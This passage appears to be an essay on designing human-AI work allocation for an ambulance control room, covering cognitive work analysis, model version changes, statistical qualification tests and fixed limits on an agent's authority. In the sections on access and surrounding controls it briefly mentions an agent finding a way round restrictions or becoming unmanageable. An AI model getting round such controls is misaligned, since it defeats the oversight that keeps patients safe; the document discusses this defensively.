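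They also can't estimate how often an agent that doesn't exist yet will fail. *Forecasting emergent risks in advanced AI systems* (2024) used the broken-links method on an imagined AGI that managed road transport, and identified 363 risks. A road authority couldn't act on all of them equally, but it could rank them by harm, because the harm depends largely on the work. For example, giving low priority to a patient who has stopped breathing is disastrous however often the agent does it.

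### An agent that changes after it starts work

A service that has tested its agent can still face these problems, because the results can soon go out of date. Suppose the service tests an agent on 200 recorded calls in March. The agent ranks only 80 of them correctly, so the service leaves the ranking to its dispatchers. In November the supplier offers a new model, which ranks 140 of the 200 calls correctly with the service's usual tools and instructions, and all 200 with tools and instructions that the supplier has adapted for such calls.

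The March and November scores come from different models, so no single agent has learned on the job. But if the service automatically receives its supplier's newest model, the effect on the control room is much the same as if one had. An allocation that left the ranking to people on grounds of competence would need to be reviewed after eight months.

The two November scores, 100% and 70%, are just as important for allocation because they come from the same model. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* distinguishes an actor's intrinsic capabilities from its functional ones, which depend on the circumstances. On this view, what the agent can do is undetermined until somebody specifies its tools, instructions and working conditions.

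An agent's abilities can also change without a new model. The service may edit the agent's instructions or connect it to another database, and some systems continue to learn while they work. An agent can even get worse without changing at all if the calls it receives no longer resemble its training data, a problem engineers call distribution shift. During a chemical leak, for example, callers might describe symptoms that were rare in that data, and checking the agent's version number would not reveal the problem.

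People's abilities change too. Ali, Tilbury and Robert (2022) point out in *Considerations for Task Allocation in Human-Robot Teams* that abilities may grow with practice and fade with disuse or fatigue. If an agent ranks most calls for a year, the service's comparison of agent and dispatcher may be wrong about both.

### Does it help that the analysis names no actor?

The main argument for using cognitive work analysis with such agents is that its first three parts do not specify who or what does the work. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* describes the boxes on a decision ladder as "truly black boxes". Somebody or something had to judge each call's urgency in March, and still has to in November. So if the supplier replaces the model, the service should be able to keep most of its analysis and revise only the parts about actors.

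It could also design the dispatchers' displays from the early parts before it knew much about the agent. In the experiments Naikar reviewed in 2011, ecological interfaces generally improved performance on complex or unusual tasks and did not worsen it on routine ones. The benefit came from the information and not only its visual form, since it remained when the ecological and comparison displays both used letters and numbers. Performance improved further as researchers added information from higher levels of the hierarchy. Dispatchers who must deal with an agent's unfamiliar mistakes might benefit in the same way, though the experiments did not test that.

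Methods that begin by comparing abilities do much worse when the agent's capabilities are not yet specified. A designer cannot even begin to use the 1983 nuclear chart, because placing the task of ranking on it requires a rating for the agent.

But describing work without its actors only prepares analysts to allocate it. They allocate it in the fourth part of the analysis, using Naikar and Elix's six criteria, several of which depend on the agent.

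| Criterion | Does the service need to know the agent? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Usually not | A law or policy can reserve a decision for a person. Some rules, however, depend on a machine passing a test. |
| Safety and reliability | Partly | The harm from a mistake depends mostly on the work. The frequency of mistakes depends on the agent. |
| Access to information or controls | Mostly not | The service decides what to connect. It does need to know whether the agent might get round a restriction. |
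| Competencies | Yes | The analysis shows what abilities the work demands, but not whether the agent has them. |
| Coordination | Yes | The service needs to know how well the agent reports and how much explaining its decisions require. |
| Workload | Yes | The dispatchers' workload depends on how many cases the agent hands back and how much checking it needs. |

Naikar and Elix expect the first four criteria to produce most of the limits that hold in every situation. For an unspecified agent, the service can apply two of these criteria fairly well, one in part and one hardly at all. It can still draw the diagram of work organisation possibilities, but it must mark the agent's entries as provisional.

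On the maritime surveillance aircraft, for example, four people could share the search for targets in 15 ways, and adding an agent gave 16 more. If nobody knows whether the agent can recognise a periscope, those 16 are guesses, though the original 15 still hold. A designer who supports only the 15 may waste a capable agent, but one who supports all 31 may build screens and train people for arrangements that will never be safe.

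An air force can allocate work to recruits without knowing exactly what each one can do, because it knows a lot about people in general. If a recruit can explain a difficult radar picture, an instructor can reasonably expect that recruit to manage an easy one. An AI agent may solve the hard case and fail the easy one, so its success on one task is weaker evidence of how it will do on the next.

*Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* (2023) acknowledged that using cognitive work analysis to design self-organising human-AI systems "has not yet been demonstrated" and might not be straightforward, because the range of AI technologies was wide and still expanding, and because analysing a whole organisation instead of one person and one machine would take a great deal of effort. It cited two grounds for optimism, the framework's record with human teams in military aircraft and studies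 that had used parts of the framework to specify automation.

In their road-maintenance case, Baber, Salmon and Waterson (2026) go somewhat further, because they place a particular AI agent in the hierarchy and identify the new tasks it creates for people. But they model an agent with a defined job, and no people or agents had to reorganise their work while the agent's abilities changed. A real demonstration would need to include such a change, ideally one that the people on shift did not expect.

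### Can a new agent change the work itself?

The argument from actor-independence also assumes that the work stays the same when the agent changes. Vicente defined the work domain as independent of any particular worker, automation or task, which seems to guarantee this. But Van den Heever and Oosthuizen assume that new technology changes the constraints of the work domain, sometimes unexpectedly.

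An invented example suggests that both are partly right. An ambulance control room has nobody to ring back callers who are waiting for an ambulance. An AI agent can ring all of them every five minutes. That adds a process near the bottom of the hierarchy and a new function above it, noticing when a waiting patient gets worse. The service may then start to judge itself by how many of these patients it identifies, which changes the values too. Only its purpose, getting help to people who need it, stays the same.

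Changes like this can also affect the second and third parts of the analysis. Patients now wait under observation, which is a new recurring situation, and dispatchers have a new strategy of holding an ambulance back for a few minutes to see whose condition changes. The analysts did not have to name the agent to describe any of this, but they probably would not have thought of it without one.

Analysts therefore have to decide which aspects of the agent to include in the model of the work domain. Some readers took Vicente's definition to exclude automation altogether. Naikar thinks that a model can include automation's relatively permanent properties but not its behaviour. Those properties could cover a lot of a conventional autopilot, but they cover much less of an agent whose supplier keeps changing the underlying model. The agent's telephone lines and connection to the booking system may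 last for years, but its skill at ranking calls may change within months. It makes sense to put that skill in the competencies analysis, where the service expects to revise it.

The agent may also change other people's work. If it finds hospital places in seconds, nurses may have less notice of each arrival, and an ambulance service that modelled only its own control room would miss this effect. In the hospital analysis by Rasmussen's group, nurses are concerned with cure, care and administration, and share parts of these domains with doctors and managers. Naikar argues that modelling several groups' perspectives lets designers help one group without creating unintended side effects for another.

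### Making the allocation depend on measured performance

If the service cannot know the agent's abilities in advance, it can base the agent's authority on measured performance. Ali and colleagues propose a similar approach for robots. They represent each task by the levels of ability it requires, and an agent's unknown ability by a belief distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible level. Every success or failure updates the distribution, which determines how far to trust the agent with the next task.

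Ali and his co-authors give the example of someone who thinks a teammate can lift 50 pounds, then sees it manage 75 and struggle with 80. They raise their estimate to 75, and will then trust it with 25 pounds but not with 100. This works because lighter weights are always easier to lift. Emergency calls can't be ranked this way, and an agent that handles a complicated cardiac case may still misjudge a child who says very little. Ali and his co-authors accept that finding the right levels of ability for a task is a limitation of their approach. Competencies analysis could help by breaking the work into the separate abilities it demands, which the service could then test one by one.

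A simple rule for the control room might let the agent rank calls without approval only after it passes a test. An agent with an error rate of 1% or more should have at most a 5% chance of passing, where an error means ranking a serious call too low.

An agent that makes this error in exactly 1% of serious calls has a probability of 0.99ⁿ of ranking *n* of them in a row without it. That probability falls below 5% when *n* reaches 299, so the agent has to rank 299 serious calls without the error. If the service allows one error, it needs 473 calls. It must choose between the two tests beforehand, because an agent that fails the shorter test and then continues to the longer one has two chances to pass.

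The shorter test often fails good agents. An agent that makes the error in only 0.2% of serious calls has a 55% chance of passing it, compared with 76% for the longer test. A bad agent can also pass if the service repeats the test often enough. If the supplier releases twelve versions in a year, all with an error rate of 1%, the chance that at least one passes the shorter test is about 46%.

The service therefore also needs a rule for taking authority away. Suppose it reviews every serious call afterwards and withdraws the agent's authority when it finds two errors in the latest 299. An agent with a 1% error rate has about an 80% chance of making at least two errors in those calls. The agent with a 0.2% rate has about a 12% chance, so the service would sometimes suspend a good agent by chance.

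How long qualification takes depends on the kind of test. With 20 serious calls a day, a test in which the agent ranks live calls without anyone seeing the results would take 15 days. Testing it on old recordings could take an afternoon, but they leave out any kind of emergency the service has not yet met. Ali and colleagues mention that giving an agent a task that seemed beyond it could show whether it has improved, at the risk of failure. In a control room, that test should be run on recordings or in simulated shifts.

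Such a rule might seem too cautious. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* cites the psychologist Gary Klein, who argues that insisting on fully safe, reliable and trustworthy technology is rigid and timid and sacrifices performance. Waiting can indeed lead to more errors. If dispatchers rank 2% of serious calls too low and the agent would do so with 1%, then over the 300 calls of a 15-day test the dispatchers will make about six errors and the agent would have made three. But if the agent's true rate is 5%, it would have made 15. The service needs the test because it doesn't know the agent's true rate. Klein's objection supports setting the threshold with the dispatchers' own error rate in mind instead of demanding perfection.

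Besides the test, a conditional rule requires people who can rank the calls whenever the agent loses its authority. If the control room needs six dispatchers without the agent and four with it, the service must be able to find two more at short notice, and those two must have kept in practice.

### Limits that hold however able the agent is

Some limits should not depend on test results. Ali and colleagues argue that where lives are at risk, allocation must consider who ethically should be allowed to do something as well as who can. The service might decide that the agent may never turn back an ambulance already on its way to a critical patient, and that a dispatcher can reverse any of the agent's decisions. The service can find candidates for such limits by breaking nodes and links, because this shows which failures would be worst and doesn't require estimating how often they will happen.

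Research on AGI divides controls in a similar way. Salmon and colleagues call for controls on developers, within the AGI and in the surrounding system. UniSC's *Managing the risks posed by artificial general intelligence* gives common sense, morals and decision rules as examples of what developers would build into an AGI, and regulation, codes of practice, monitoring and infrastructure as examples of controls in the surrounding system.

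When an agent's abilities are unknown, the controls around it are more reliable than those that depend on its abilities, because the service can inspect them itself. For example, the service can check whether the booking system accepts a second reservation for the same patient more easily than it can check whether the agent has acquired common sense. These controls still depend partly on the agent's ability, since a more capable agent may find a way round them, and an agent that people could no longer manage would make them pointless. It is safer to withhold a connection the agent doesn't need than to provide the connection and forbid the agent to use it.

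Fixed limits hold even when the agent would do better than a person, which is the opposite drawback from conditional limits. The rule that the agent may not turn back ambulances will someday keep one on its way to a patient who has recovered while somebody nearby is dying. A dispatcher can still turn it back, so the rule delays help by the time it takes to reach a dispatcher. A limit that nobody can override needs a much stronger justification.

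### Repeating the analysis after a change

Van den Heever and Oosthuizen propose a cycle for introducing new technology into an existing organisation. Analysts start with a baseline model of the organisation as it is. They then add the proposed technology to the model and look for new possibilities it would create. If a new possibility is acceptable, the design goes ahead. If it is undesirable but manageable, the analysts record the control it requires. If no control would be enough, the designers have to change the design. Each approved change becomes part of the baseline for the next one. The researchers demonstrated the approach on a real system and asked focus groups of experts to judge it.

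Applying the cycle to the agent that rings waiting callers would reveal the new function before anyone used it. It would also reveal risks, such as the agent reassuring a caller who ought to be worried. The service could accept the calls on condition that the agent passes every report of a new symptom to a dispatcher.

The cycle depends on somebody proposing a change and waiting for approval, but a new version of a model may arrive with no design to review and only a general description of its improvements. Repeating all five parts for every version would also be impractical, because analysts who need six weeks for a full analysis cannot keep up with a supplier that releases a version every month. The service therefore has to decide how much of the analysis to repeat based on what has changed.

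| What has changed | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| The model, with the same tools and instructions | The performance test, the competencies analysis and simulated shifts with dispatchers |
| The agent's instructions | The performance test and any procedure that refers to them |
| A tool or source of information | The check on access, the broken-links analysis around the new connection, then the tests |
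| The agent can do something that nobody in the control room could do before | Work domain analysis, and whatever depends on it |
| Nothing that anyone knows of, but errors are increasing | The performance test on recent calls, to find out whether the calls have changed |

This is much less work than starting again, and it is where actor-independence is most useful. For most new versions, the service could leave the first three parts unchanged. The risk is in the fourth row, because someone has to notice that the agent can do something new, and the supplier may not know which improvements matter to an ambulance service. Dispatchers are likely to notice first, so the service should ask them.

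The contract can solve part of the timing problem by requiring the supplier to keep the old version of the model running while the service tests the new one. If the supplier replaces the model every 30 days and qualification on live calls takes 15 days, an agent that stops working during each test will have authority only half the time. With a 15-day overlap, the old version can continue to rank calls while the new one ranks the same calls without the dispatchers seeing its results. The supplier may sometimes have to withdraw a version immediately, for example because of a security flaw, and the dispatchers will then have to rank the calls themselves.
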